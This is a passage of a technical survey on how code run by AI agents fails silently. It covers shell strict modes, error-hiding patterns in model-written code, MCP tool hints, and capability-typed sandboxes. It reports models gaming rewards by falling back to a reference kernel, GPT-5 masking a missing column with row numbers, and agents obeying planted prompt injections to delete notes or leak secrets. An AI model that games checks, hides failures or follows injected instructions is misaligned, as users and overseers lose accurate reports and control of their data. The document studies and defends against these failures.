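There is little evidence on strict modes. Dong and colleagues found the `set` command in 25.5% of their scripts. The command has many other uses, so probably fewer scripts than that use it to turn on a strict setting, although a script can also turn one on in its first line. ShellCheck reported masked exit codes of the kind `local` causes in 8.7% of the scripts.

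They also read 200 changes that developers had labeled bug fixes and found 57 bugs caused by misusing Bash or its commands. Nine involved quotation marks, eight files and folders (often because the script assumed they existed), and six error handling. In some of those six, a failing command had ended the script, and developers added `|| true` so that it would continue. By this count, strict settings address a modest share of shell bugs, but the count includes only bugs that developers noticed, and silent failures are easy to miss.

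Lazarek and colleagues collected 116 documented bugs from 61 shell programs and observed that most real shell bugs are "perfectly normal executions according to the shell's semantics". Their examples of deletions with an unquoted path include Apple's 2001 iTunes updater, which wiped users' drives. If such a path contains a space, Bash splits it in two, and `rm` receives the name of a different folder. Another script moved many files to a target that was not a folder, so each file replaced the one before it. Gupta believed something similar had happened in the Gemini CLI loss. Every command in such a script can succeed, so strict settings have no failure to detect.

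Their own tool, SaSh, looks for these problems before a script runs. It works through the possible outcomes of each step, such as `cd` succeeding or failing, and checks whether any leads to a dangerous deletion. It found 115 of the 116 bugs and raised no false alarms about them on the repaired scripts, while ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. The comparison favors SaSh because its designers derived their bug categories from the same collection. It is more telling that SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, which had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

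None of these sources isolates the benefit of strict modes, for people or for agents. *Bash in the Wild* counts habits and repairs, and the SaSh experiments compare checking tools. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* recommends `pipefail` but did not test it. Theory Delta's *Error suppression patterns common in scripts will silently break your agent* (2026) recommends all three settings for every script an agent runs, but lists as an open question whether they improve results or only make more errors visible. A runtime developer could test this by giving agents the same tasks with `pipefail` on and off and counting how often they report that tests passed when no test had run.

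### Stopping halfway

A script that stops at the first error leaves its earlier steps in place, and sometimes that is worse than carrying on.

```bash
set -e
touch maintenance.flag     # the website now shows "back soon"
./backup.sh
rm maintenance.flag        # the website returns
```

If the backup fails, `set -e` ends the script before it removes the maintenance flag, and the website stays offline until somebody notices. Without the setting, the website comes back online but has no new backup. A better script removes the flag whether or not the backup succeeds, and still reports any failure. In Bash, the line `trap 'rm -f maintenance.flag' EXIT` removes the flag whenever the script ends.

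A single command can also partly fail. `rm a b c` may delete two of the files and fail on the third, and its exit code does not identify which file failed. The problem is worse in pipelines, because all their commands run at the same time. delx.au (2016) describes a script that downloads a compressed database with `curl --fail`, unpacks it and pipes it into PostgreSQL. If the connection breaks, the unpacking program still passes on what it has unpacked, and PostgreSQL inserts it. `pipefail` would report the failure, but only after part of the data was in the database.

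Databases solve this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. This one moves 50 dollars between two accounts:

```sql
START TRANSACTION;
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 50 WHERE id = 1;
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance + 50 WHERE id = 2;
COMMIT;
```

A program might transfer 50 dollars between two accounts with two updates in one transaction. If the connection breaks before `COMMIT`, the database discards both updates. The program still has to stop when it gets an error. In MySQL, if the second update fails and the program sends `COMMIT` anyway, the first account loses 50 dollars and the second gains nothing. PostgreSQL is stricter and does not commit a transaction after an error.

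MySQL's default strict mode makes an exception for some older table types that do not support transactions. If a program inserts many rows into such a table and a bad value appears after the first row, MySQL adjusts the value and continues, because stopping with an error would leave only some of the rows in the table.

Shells have no general equivalent of a transaction. The price script above shows the problem, since Bash empties `prices.csv` before `curl` starts. With `--fail`, the script stops loudly, but the old prices are already gone. A common workaround is to do the risky step on a copy:

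```bash
curl --fail "$url" > prices.new && mv prices.new prices.csv
```

If the download fails, the old file is untouched. If it succeeds, `mv` replaces the file in a single step, provided both names are on the same filesystem. This works for one file, but not for a script that changes files in several places, restarts a server and sends an email. Transactions are also limited, because they cover only the database's own data, and MySQL cannot roll back some commands at all. `DROP TABLE`, for instance, commits immediately, so an agent that runs it inside a transaction loses the table even if it then rolls back.

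## Generated code that hides its own errors

Code that calls a fail-loud tool can still hide the tool's errors. In a shell, this happens by accident when a pipe masks an exit code. In languages such as Python, hiding an error requires explicit code, which language models often write.

The simplest way is a *catch-all handler*, which catches every exception and carries on.

```python
# Hides the error
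try:
    save_order(order)
except Exception:
    pass
print("Order saved")

# Lets it through
save_order(order)
print("Order saved")
```

A *fallback value* replaces a result that the program could not get. Here, a shop that cannot reach its exchange-rate service treats one euro as one dollar:

```python
# Hides the error
try:
    rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")
except ConnectionError:
    rate = 1.0

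# Lets it through
rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")
```

*Placeholder data* replaces an entire input with made-up values. A model may add it to get a script running before the real file exists, and a sales chart drawn from it then shows sales that never happened.

```python
# Hides the error
if os.path.exists("sales.csv"):
    sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
else:
    sales = pd.DataFrame({"month": ["Jan", "Feb"], "revenue": [12000, 13500]})

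# Lets it through
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
```

A model can also make an error message go away by *removing the check* that produced it:

```python
# Hides the error
send(invoice)

# Lets it through
if invoice.total != sum(item.price for item in invoice.items):
    raise ValueError(f"Wrong total on invoice {invoice.number}")
send(invoice)
```

Finally, a *retry* can end in an empty result. Trying again after a timeout is sensible, but after the third failure this function reports that there are no orders:

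```python
# Hides the error
def fetch_orders():
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return api.get_orders()
        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(1)
    return []

# Lets it through
def fetch_orders():
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return api.get_orders()
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(1)
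```

In the first three cases, the model added lines that hide the error, and deleting those lines is enough to expose it.

### The missing column

Jamie Twiss tested how models respond to an error they cannot fix and described the results in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum. Hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarizes the article. Twiss used a short Python program that read a table and then used a column the table did not have. Twiss sent the code and the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so the best a model could do was point out the problem or help the user find it.

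GPT-4 gave a useful answer in all ten trials, for instance by explaining that the column was probably missing or by adding a check for it. In nine of ten trials, GPT-4.1 wrote code that listed the table's columns, so that the user could see what was there. GPT-5 made the error disappear every time by using the row numbers instead:

```python
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # stops: no such column
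df["new_column"] = df.index + 1            # runs, with different data
```

GPT-5's guess has some basis, since someone might call a row number an "index value". But the user gets a column of plausible numbers and no sign that the model guessed. The ban on commentary made this worse, because the model could mention the guess only in the code.

Twiss also argued that the leading models stopped improving in 2025 and then began to get worse. One impossible task, graded by one person, is weak evidence for that, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The later studies count error handlers in existing code and don't repeat the test, so they cannot show whether current models would still swap the column.

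### How common hidden errors are

The largest count comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran checking tools on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that five coding assistants had made to public projects. Broad exception handling was the most common problem the assistants introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues. All of these cases were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of the issues. JavaScript has no comparable rule because its `catch` always catches everything.

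In one case, Claude Code changed how ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, loads a metadata file. If the file was damaged, a bare `except: pass` silently skipped it. The project fixed this within hours. Across all issue types, 22.7% of issues remained in the latest version of the code.

Liu and colleagues did not analyze human commits, so these figures do not show that models are worse than people. A broad handler doesn't always hide an error, since it may report it before continuing.

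Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, did compare the two. Parris matched 955 files from coding agents' contributions with 955 human-written files of the same language and similar size, and scanned them for code that conceals failure. The agents' files had 0.435 serious findings each, and the human ones 0.242. The gap was widest in Python, at 2.3 times the human rate, and narrowest in TypeScript, at 1.4 times. But it did not extend to every kind of concealment:

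| Check | Failures in agents' files | Failures in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or overly broad exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Empty return values that could mean failure | 30 | 32 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The agents' excess is mostly in exception handlers. On this evidence, they did not write more fallbacks than people do. The matching also ignored the files' purpose, and a program that calls many web services needs more handlers than one that does arithmetic. Parris chose the checks to fit a theory about training and says that not every finding is a defect.

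Older models seem to show a different pattern. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions with versions that GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from the descriptions. In Java, catching generic exceptions was among the five most frequent problems in the human code, with about 10,000 cases, but was not in the top five for any of the models. The models' functions were also much shorter, averaging about 8 lines compared with 14, so there was less code in which to catch anything. However, DeepSeek-Coder's top five included about 14,000 calls to `printStackTrace`, which programmers typically put in a handler, where it prints the error and lets the program continue.

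Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and parameter checks. Nogueira and colleagues also observed that generated code often omits basic input validation. In Python, an unhandled exception still produces a visible error. But many C functions report failure through their return value, and a program that doesn't check it keeps running after the failure. DeepSeek-Coder's C code had 17,010 unchecked return values, more than twice the total number of checking defects in any other model's code or in the human programmers' code.

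The two comparisons appear to disagree about broad handlers. Parris looked at files from agents working in real projects, while Improta and colleagues had older models write single functions from a description. Such a function may contain nothing likely to fail. Newer training methods may also have led models to write more exception handlers, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often wrote Java code that threw generic exceptions. This is a different problem from hiding errors, because throwing an exception signals the failure. But callers who want to handle that particular failure have to catch a very broad type, and they may catch unrelated errors with it.

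### Whether training causes it

Many programmers blame training for code that hides its own errors. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that whatever the labs were doing during reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions". *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* gives the example of a function that returns 0 when its database query fails. Such a function may pass a test that it would have failed by crashing.

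Parris calls this the reward-shaped failure hypothesis and extends it to human raters, who may prefer a program that returns something to one that stops. All three accounts of how the commercial models came to behave this way are conjecture. The scan results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit other explanations. Models may write broad exception handlers because they learn from human code, which is full of them, or because choosing the right exception often requires knowledge of the rest of the project, which a model may not have seen.

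There is direct evidence from a narrow field. A *GPU kernel* is a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip, and researchers train models to write fast ones. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, scored each attempt like this:

- If the result is wrong or the program crashes, the score is 0.
- If the result is correct, the score is 0.3 plus the speed relative to the standard version. A kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2.3.

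In early experiments, a small model often wrapped its code in a `try` statement and called the standard version. In outline, such a program looks like this:

```python
def forward(x):
    try:
        return new_kernel(x)        # crashes
    except Exception:
        return standard_version(x)  # correct, so it earns a reward
```

This scores about 1.3, because the result is correct and the speed is about the same as before. Without the handler, the same broken kernel would score 0. Baronio and colleagues explain that if a model cannot yet write working kernels, such tricks may be the only attempts that earn a reward, so training reinforces them strongly. When they also rewarded code that merely compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

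Other teams have had similar trouble. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks, including a program whose optimized branch never runs, so it always falls back to the standard version. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) found that AutoTriton, a released model, cheated in about 10% of cases on a set of basic tasks, even though its training included a rule against some forms of cheating. That figure includes other tricks, such as writing a kernel and never calling it.

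These experiments establish that rewarding a model for working output can teach it to hide a failure behind a fallback, but not how much of the exception handling in everyday generated code comes from training. Parris proposes comparing a model's code on the same tasks before and after training on human feedback. That would be a much better test than scanning public code, particularly if it also included a version trained on automatic scores.

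The kernel studies also suggest a remedy. Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model and gave a score of 0 to any answer that used the standard operators. For ordinary code, a developer could include tasks with missing input and reward the programs that report it.

### What languages and tools can prevent

Some languages return errors as ordinary values instead of throwing exceptions. Rust does this, and both of these lines satisfy its rule that a program must handle a possible error first:

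```rust
let rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")?;                 // passes the error on
let rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD").unwrap_or(1.0);   // hides it
```

As with null safety, the compiler makes the programmer choose how to handle a failure but cannot check whether the choice is right. The advantage is that the fallback is visible in the line it affects and covers only that call, whereas a `try` block covers everything inside it, including failures its author never thought of.

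*LACUNA* (2026) lets a running program ask an agent to write code. A compiler checks the code before it runs, and if the agent cannot produce acceptable code after several attempts, the call throws an exception. But the agent's code may itself call another agent, and a `try` block around the outer call also catches compile failures from the inner one, even if they are unrelated. *LACUNA* therefore offers a second form of the call, which returns the failure as a value that the program can handle immediately.

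Java's *checked exceptions* are a compromise. If a function declares that it may throw an `IOException`, the compiler rejects any caller that neither catches the exception nor declares it in turn. The quickest way to satisfy the compiler is an empty handler:

```java
try {
    saveOrder(order);
} catch (IOException e) {
}
```

Declaring the exception is better but may mean changing every function up the call chain, so checked exceptions can encourage programs to hide the errors they were meant to expose. They also don't apply to many common errors, such as using a null. None of the studies above measures whether checked exceptions make generated code hide fewer errors.

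*Lint rules*, which flag suspicious patterns in code, can forbid broad handlers. Pylint has such a rule for Python and PMD has one for Java. These rules take little effort to turn on and are worth using, but Pylint's would flag only the first of the five listings at the start of this section. The exchange-rate code satisfies the rule by catching a specific exception, but then returns a made-up number. An agent can also turn the rule off for a line by adding a comment.

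Asking a second model to review the code may not solve the problem. Parris had MiniMax-M2 review three files, and it passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Some of those failures may have been false alarms, so this is only a hint that models also overlook hidden errors when they review code.

Tests that assert failure are more useful, because they examine what the program does rather than how the code looks. This one cuts off the exchange-rate service and passes only if the error gets through:

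```python
def test_no_exchange_rate(monkeypatch):
    def offline(*args):
        raise ConnectionError("service unreachable")
    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "fetch_rate", offline)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        shop.price_in_dollars(10)
```

Similar tests could catch all five kinds of hidden error, for instance by deleting the sales file or supplying an invoice with the wrong total. But somebody has to think of each failure, and people and agents tend to test the normal case first. If the agent that wrote the fallback also writes the test, the test may just check that the rate is 1.0. It is safer for the user to specify, before the agent starts, what should happen when a service is down.

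A developer can also put the rule in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends instructions that forbid broad `try`/`catch` blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". This suggests that OpenAI considers these patterns common enough to need a rule. But the same prompt includes an instruction to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and deliver a working version, which could encourage such fallbacks. OpenAI says it tuned the prompt on internal tests, but gives no figures for the effect of forbidding these patterns.

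### When a fallback is right

A crash is often the wrong response to an error. An online shop, for example, should not go offline because its recommendation service is down. *CatchAll* (2026), which uses language models to write exception handlers, argues that catching specific exceptions close to where they occur lets a program continue or end safely. The review guidelines in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also allow fallbacks for expected failures but warn against swallowing unexpected ones.

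That distinction is necessary but not sufficient, since the shop's programmer expected the exchange-rate service to fail occasionally. The rate of 1.0 is wrong because it is indistinguishable downstream from a real rate. A fallback is therefore acceptable if it handles a specific, expected failure and whoever uses the result either can see that it is a substitute or has no reason to care.

| Failure | Acceptable fallback | Fallback that hides the error |
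|---|---|---|
| The recommendation service is down | Show the page without recommendations | Show random products as "chosen for you" |
| There is no current exchange rate | Show yesterday's rate with its date | Use a rate of 1.0 |
| A fraud check times out | Hold the order for review | Mark the order as checked |
| The database rejects an order | Tell the customer that the order failed | Show "Order saved" |

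The people who run the service also need to know when it is down. Customers may not notice that the recommendations are missing, so if the program raises no alarm, the service could stay down for weeks.

An agent often cannot tell whether a fallback is acceptable. Yesterday's exchange rate may be fine for a price on a web page but unacceptable in an audited account, and the code may not show which one the user is building. When it can't tell, the agent should let the error through and mention the possible fallback to the user, because a missing fallback shows up the first time the service fails, while a wrong one may go unnoticed as long as the numbers look plausible.

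## Labels and types that declare what a tool may change

A tool can return a correct value and still do damage, for example by overwriting a file. Anything an operation does besides returning a value, such as writing a file, sending a message or cancelling a booking, is an *effect*. The schema for a tool's parameters normally doesn't describe its effects, so a runtime needs some other declaration to allow `list_files` more freely than `delete_files`.

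These declarations differ in strength. Suppose the author of a search tool declares it read-only, and a colleague later adds a line that deletes old files:

- If the declaration is a *label*, a note that the author attaches to the tool, nothing checks it against the code. The tool deletes the files.
- If the declaration is part of a *type*, the compiler compares it with the code and rejects the new line before anyone can run the tool.
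- If the declaration is a *permission*, which a runtime or an operating system enforces while the code runs, the tool starts but the deletion fails with an error.

In this example the wrong label fails silently, while the type and the permission fail loudly, the type at an earlier stage.

### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can attach four hints to each tool. The table follows the definitions in the protocol's Python library for the current specification, released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

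| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool "does not modify its environment" | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool "may perform destructive updates"; when false, it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

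The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as one that may destroy data. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only, and a tool can be both destructive and idempotent. For example, deleting the same file twice leaves the disk as it was after the first deletion. Unlike a payment, the deletion is therefore safe for a runtime to repeat after a timeout, provided nobody has created a new file with that name in the meantime.

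The Model Context Protocol's C# library documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, has a stricter definition of read-only, under which a tool cannot create, update or delete data "in any system". By that standard, a search tool that saves the user's queries on a remote server is not read-only, even if it doesn't change the user's own files.

All four are hints because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported in March that this troubled reviewers from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. The compromise was to make clients distrust hints by default and let each decide how much weight to give them.

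The specification warns that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers. Taken literally, this rule is stricter than the danger requires. If a server falsely labels a tool as safe, the runtime may skip a confirmation it needed, but falsely labeling a tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary confirmation. A runtime could therefore let hints from unknown servers add precautions but not remove them.

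A hint also describes a whole tool, not a single call, so a shell tool carries the same hints whether the agent lists a folder or deletes it. An honest author has to mark the tool destructive, and a runtime that acted on that hint would interrupt the user for every command. The agenda of an MCP working group, whose members include people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, includes whether to evaluate some hints at run time.

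### How accurate the hints are

Many server developers don't use the hints at all. In the random sample of servers that Afsar launched, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had none. The servers fell into two groups, 72 with hints on every tool and 122 with hints on none.

A missing hint can do harm because few runtimes apply the cautious defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 server repositories from the official MCP registry and 41 open-source runtimes (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents). By default, 32 of the 41 runtimes ran ordinary tool calls without asking the user. On 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because the runtime either asked anyway or never asked. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, used the hints to decide whether to ask.

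On the server side, an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step (95% interval 82% to 95%). About 70% had no destructive hint either, and the other 20% had only the hint. These two figures are less certain than their total, with a 95% interval of 43% to 88% for the first.

Yao and colleagues also ran a small server whose `delete_note` tool carried the destructive hint and no other protection. Five of the runtimes they tested deleted a note without asking. In further trials, the list of notes contained an instruction to delete a second note that the user had not mentioned. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. Models tried to obey the instruction 180 times on this server, and all 180 deletions succeeded. Some servers instead require the caller to set `confirm=true`, but the model can set it without the user's approval, and in these trials it often did.

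A calculation in the same paper comes closest to an audit of the hints' accuracy. If every runtime asked the user before running any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs of a destructive tool and an application with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose hints label them read-only or non-destructive. Counting the destructive tools that the scanner missed, the share across all 41 runtimes would be at least 10.6%.

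Some of these hints may be correct. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, but MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additions, and a server's developer could reasonably regard a new message as an addition. Human reviewers also disagreed with some of the "destructive" verdicts, such as the one on renaming a project.

The cautious rule would also interrupt users much more often. For tools that the scanner flagged as destructive but that turned out to be harmless, the share of tool-application pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. An accurate read-only hint would remove these prompts, but skipping a prompt because of a hint requires trusting the server.

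The prose descriptions that agents read are not fully reliable either. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most mismatches concerned what a tool does rather than hidden effects, and overclaiming was the most prominent kind. A tool described as searching local and cloud files might search only the local ones. An example of a hidden effect is a weather tool that also stores the requested city in the user's history.

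### Working out a tool's effects from its code

A label is more trustworthy if software derives it from the code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, a paper from Brown University, start from a tool whose description is misleading by omission. In outline, it looks like this:

```python
@tool(description="Writes `content` to file at `path`")
def write_file(self, path, content):
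    self.metrics.send({"method": "write_file", "bytes": len(content)})
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(content)
```

The description is accurate about the file, but the tool also sends its name and the size of the content to a metrics service. That may be harmless for an open-source project but unacceptable for a company's private code. A client that reads only the description doesn't know about this reporting, so it can't decide whether to allow it.

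Adam and colleagues analyze the tool's code without running it. Their program follows every path through the code to find calls to functions that write files or use the network, and produces a short summary called a *synopsis*. For a Rust version of this tool, the synopsis lists a file write that depends on `path` and a network write that depends on `content`. The client compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call. If the policy forbids network use while sensitive code is open, the client rejects the call.

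The analysis can detect that the tool writes a file, but not which file, because the agent supplies the path later. A policy such as "write only inside the project folder" would therefore block the tool entirely. To avoid this, the tool's developer wraps the write in a *sandbox*, a piece of code that receives the policy with each call and checks the actual path just before writing. Since the developer might forget a wrapper, a second analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that the tool passes the policy to it unchanged.

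They compared four set-ups on three scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the agent and the tool did what the user wanted and one with an unwanted effect, such as uploading a secret key to GitHub.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
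| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The test by Adam and colleagues is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because they replayed recorded sessions and gave the client a suitable policy each time. In practice, somebody has to write that policy. A client that uses a remote server also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code. The prototype works on Rust, whose strict types make effects easier to find. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would have to reject more valid calls to stay safe.

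### Effects as part of a type

In most languages, a function's type describes only its inputs and outputs. A function that measures a file and one that deletes it might both take a path and return a number.

In an *effect system*, a function's type includes the effects it may have, such as writing to the disk. Java's checked exceptions are a limited example, because they cover only the effect of throwing an exception. A function also has the effects of any function it calls. If `tidy` calls `delete_file`, which writes to the disk, the compiler rejects a declaration of `tidy` that omits this effect. A function with no effects is called *pure*. Once the compiler accepts a function as pure, nobody has to read its code, or the code of anything it calls, to rule out a hidden deletion.

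Another way to track effects is through *capabilities*. A capability is a value that a program must hold to cause a given effect. If the compiler tracks which capabilities a function can reach, it can also determine which effects the function can have.

### Tracked capabilities in Scala

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply this idea to code that agents write in Scala 3. Martin Odersky created Scala, and the tracking is an experimental feature of the language. To keep an agent from leaking a secret file, it works like this:

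1. The agent's code asks the library for a folder and receives a capability for the files in it. From that it gets `f`, a capability for one output file.
2. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that writes text to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. A pure function has a plain arrow, as in `String -> Int`.
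3. The library hands over the secret text inside a container called `Classified`. The agent cannot open the container. It can pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result in a new container.
4. `map` accepts only pure functions, and the compiler checks this before any of the agent's code runs.

The compiler accepts this snippet, which measures the length of the secret:

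```scala
secret.map(s => s.length)
```

It rejects this one, which tries to copy the secret to the output file:

```scala
secret.map(s => f.write(s))
```

The second function uses `f`, so it is not pure, and the compiler reports an error. The agent reads the error and can try something else, and the output file is unchanged. If the agent prints the container, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the contents.

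The same mechanism puts a time limit on access. A folder capability is valid only inside the block of code that requested it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
```

This code tries to return a function that would read a file after the block has ended. The compiler rejects the code because the function's type would have to mention `fs`, which does not exist outside the block.

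Odersky and colleagues packaged these checks in an MCP server called TACIT. TACIT compiles the Scala code an agent sends and runs it only if it passes the checks. A *safe mode* forbids features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type conversions, and turns on null safety. Some limits can be checked only when the code runs. If the agent asks for `/data` and then opens a path outside it, the library throws an exception.

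### What the TACIT experiments tested

For the main security test, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of API keys, database contents and confidential documents. Each model had 131 trials in each of two modes. In 120 of the 131, an ordinary task came with one of ten prompt injections designed to make the agent reveal a secret. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or impersonated someone with authority.

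| Model | Trials with a leak, typed protection | Trials with a leak, no typed protection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

With the protection in place, Claude still completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks and MiniMax completed 90.0%. Some of those tasks, such as summarizing a confidential incident report, needed the secrets. The agent could get the summary by sending the container to a second, trusted model, which returned it in another container.

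The zeros follow almost directly from the design, since the agent never received the text of a secret outside its container. They show that the implementation withstood these attacks, but they depend on someone having marked the right folder as confidential. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests that the team adapted to TACIT, one attack succeeded.

These trials tested information leaks and did not measure whether an agent deleted or overwrote the wrong file. Odersky and colleagues also list correctness as a non-goal. Their types limit an agent to permitted operations, but it can still use those operations to produce a wrong result.

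A second set of experiments tested whether the extra rules made agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, a simulation of airline and shop customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the gain to the typed results and the compiler's error messages. But the agents also switched from single calls to whole programs, which may explain part of it. Running the same Scala programs with and without capability tracking would separate the two effects.

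On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. This five-problem difference could easily be chance.

The compiler's strictness added little time. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the domain, and one or two attempts were usually enough. Recurring compile errors included violations of the null-safety rules and dollar signs in text, which Scala can read as the start of a variable name.

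### Checking an action before any of it runs

The same research group developed *LACUNA*, whose compiler accepts or rejects each action an agent writes as a whole. In one example, a program holds a balance of 100 and asks an agent to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The agent writes:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"     // text instead of a whole number
```

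The first line is fine, but the second has a type error, so neither line runs and the balance is still 100. If types were checked only during execution, the first line would already have subtracted 50, and a retry might subtract another 50. Checking types before execution partly solves the problem of scripts that stop halfway.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of generated actions, with an average of 0.7 retries per question. On τ²-bench, *LACUNA* solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. These figures show that agents can work under such a check, but they don't measure how many rejected actions would have changed anything. Some would have stopped with an error in any language.

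The guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects. If an accepted action deletes one file and then fails because the disk is full, the file stays deleted. If an action calls another agent and the compiler rejects that agent's code, the steps that the outer action ran before the call have already taken effect.

*LACUNA* can also use Scala's capability tracking, which limits the agent to the capabilities available where the request appears in the program. For example, a developer who wants a summary of a report can make the request where no file-writing capability is available, and the compiler will reject any code that tries to write a file.

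### The right type and the wrong file

A deletion with a mistaken target is a harder case. Suppose a library offers a function that deletes a file in a folder the agent may use. The user wants to remove last year's sales figures, and the agent writes the wrong year:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project/reports"): fs =>
  deleteFile(fs, "sales_2026.csv")     // the user meant sales_2025.csv
```

The compiler accepts this because `deleteFile` needs a capability for the folder and a piece of text, and it gets both. A destructive hint on the tool would be accurate, and a sandbox around the folder would allow the call because the file is inside it. The function deletes the current figures and reports success, which is a silent failure by the definition at the start. None of the three kinds of declaration prevents it.

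The `cancelReservation` function in the τ²-bench experiment has the same weakness. It takes the reservation number as text, so any customer's reservation number has the right type.

More specific types would help a little. A library could define a type for drafts, let only a function that lists drafts create values of that type, and offer a `deleteDraft` function that accepts only that type. The agent could then no longer delete a final report by mistake, but it could still delete the wrong draft. Somebody also has to foresee each such distinction and write the code for it.

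Narrower permissions catch more of these mistakes, as one scenario from Brown shows. An agent had to save a key in the project folder but guessed the wrong location. The unprotected tool created the file there, whereas the sandbox for that call allowed writes only to the intended places and blocked the write. This worked because the policy came from outside the agent. If the agent names the file it wants permission for, it is likely to make the same mistake in the request as in the operation.

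### Permissions that end with a subtask

A permission can also be narrow in time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, points out that coding agents often keep access for a whole task when they need it for one step. PORTICO, the system in the paper, hands out capabilities that it can take back. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting that affects two files:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the test.
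2. It asks to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because nothing in the task's written contract allows this.
3. It asks for `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as one the agent may need, so PORTICO issues temporary *handles*, one for reading the file and one for writing to it.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO takes this as the end of the subtask and cancels the handles.
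5. The agent tries to use an old handle again. PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Agents completed their tasks equally often with both. After the subtask had ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle and, in a separate check, all six late writes. The other version allowed all of them. Because that version could not revoke access, the equal task success is more informative than the difference in rejections. It suggests that agents don't need to keep access after a subtask ends, at least in a small set of prepared tasks.

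In the deletion example above, revoking access shortens the period in which a mistake can happen. An agent that cleaned up one folder an hour ago could no longer delete anything there. But if the agent picks the wrong file while it still has access to both, the call is valid. A contract that lists `sales_2025.csv` as the only file to delete would block that call, if whoever wrote the contract got the year right.

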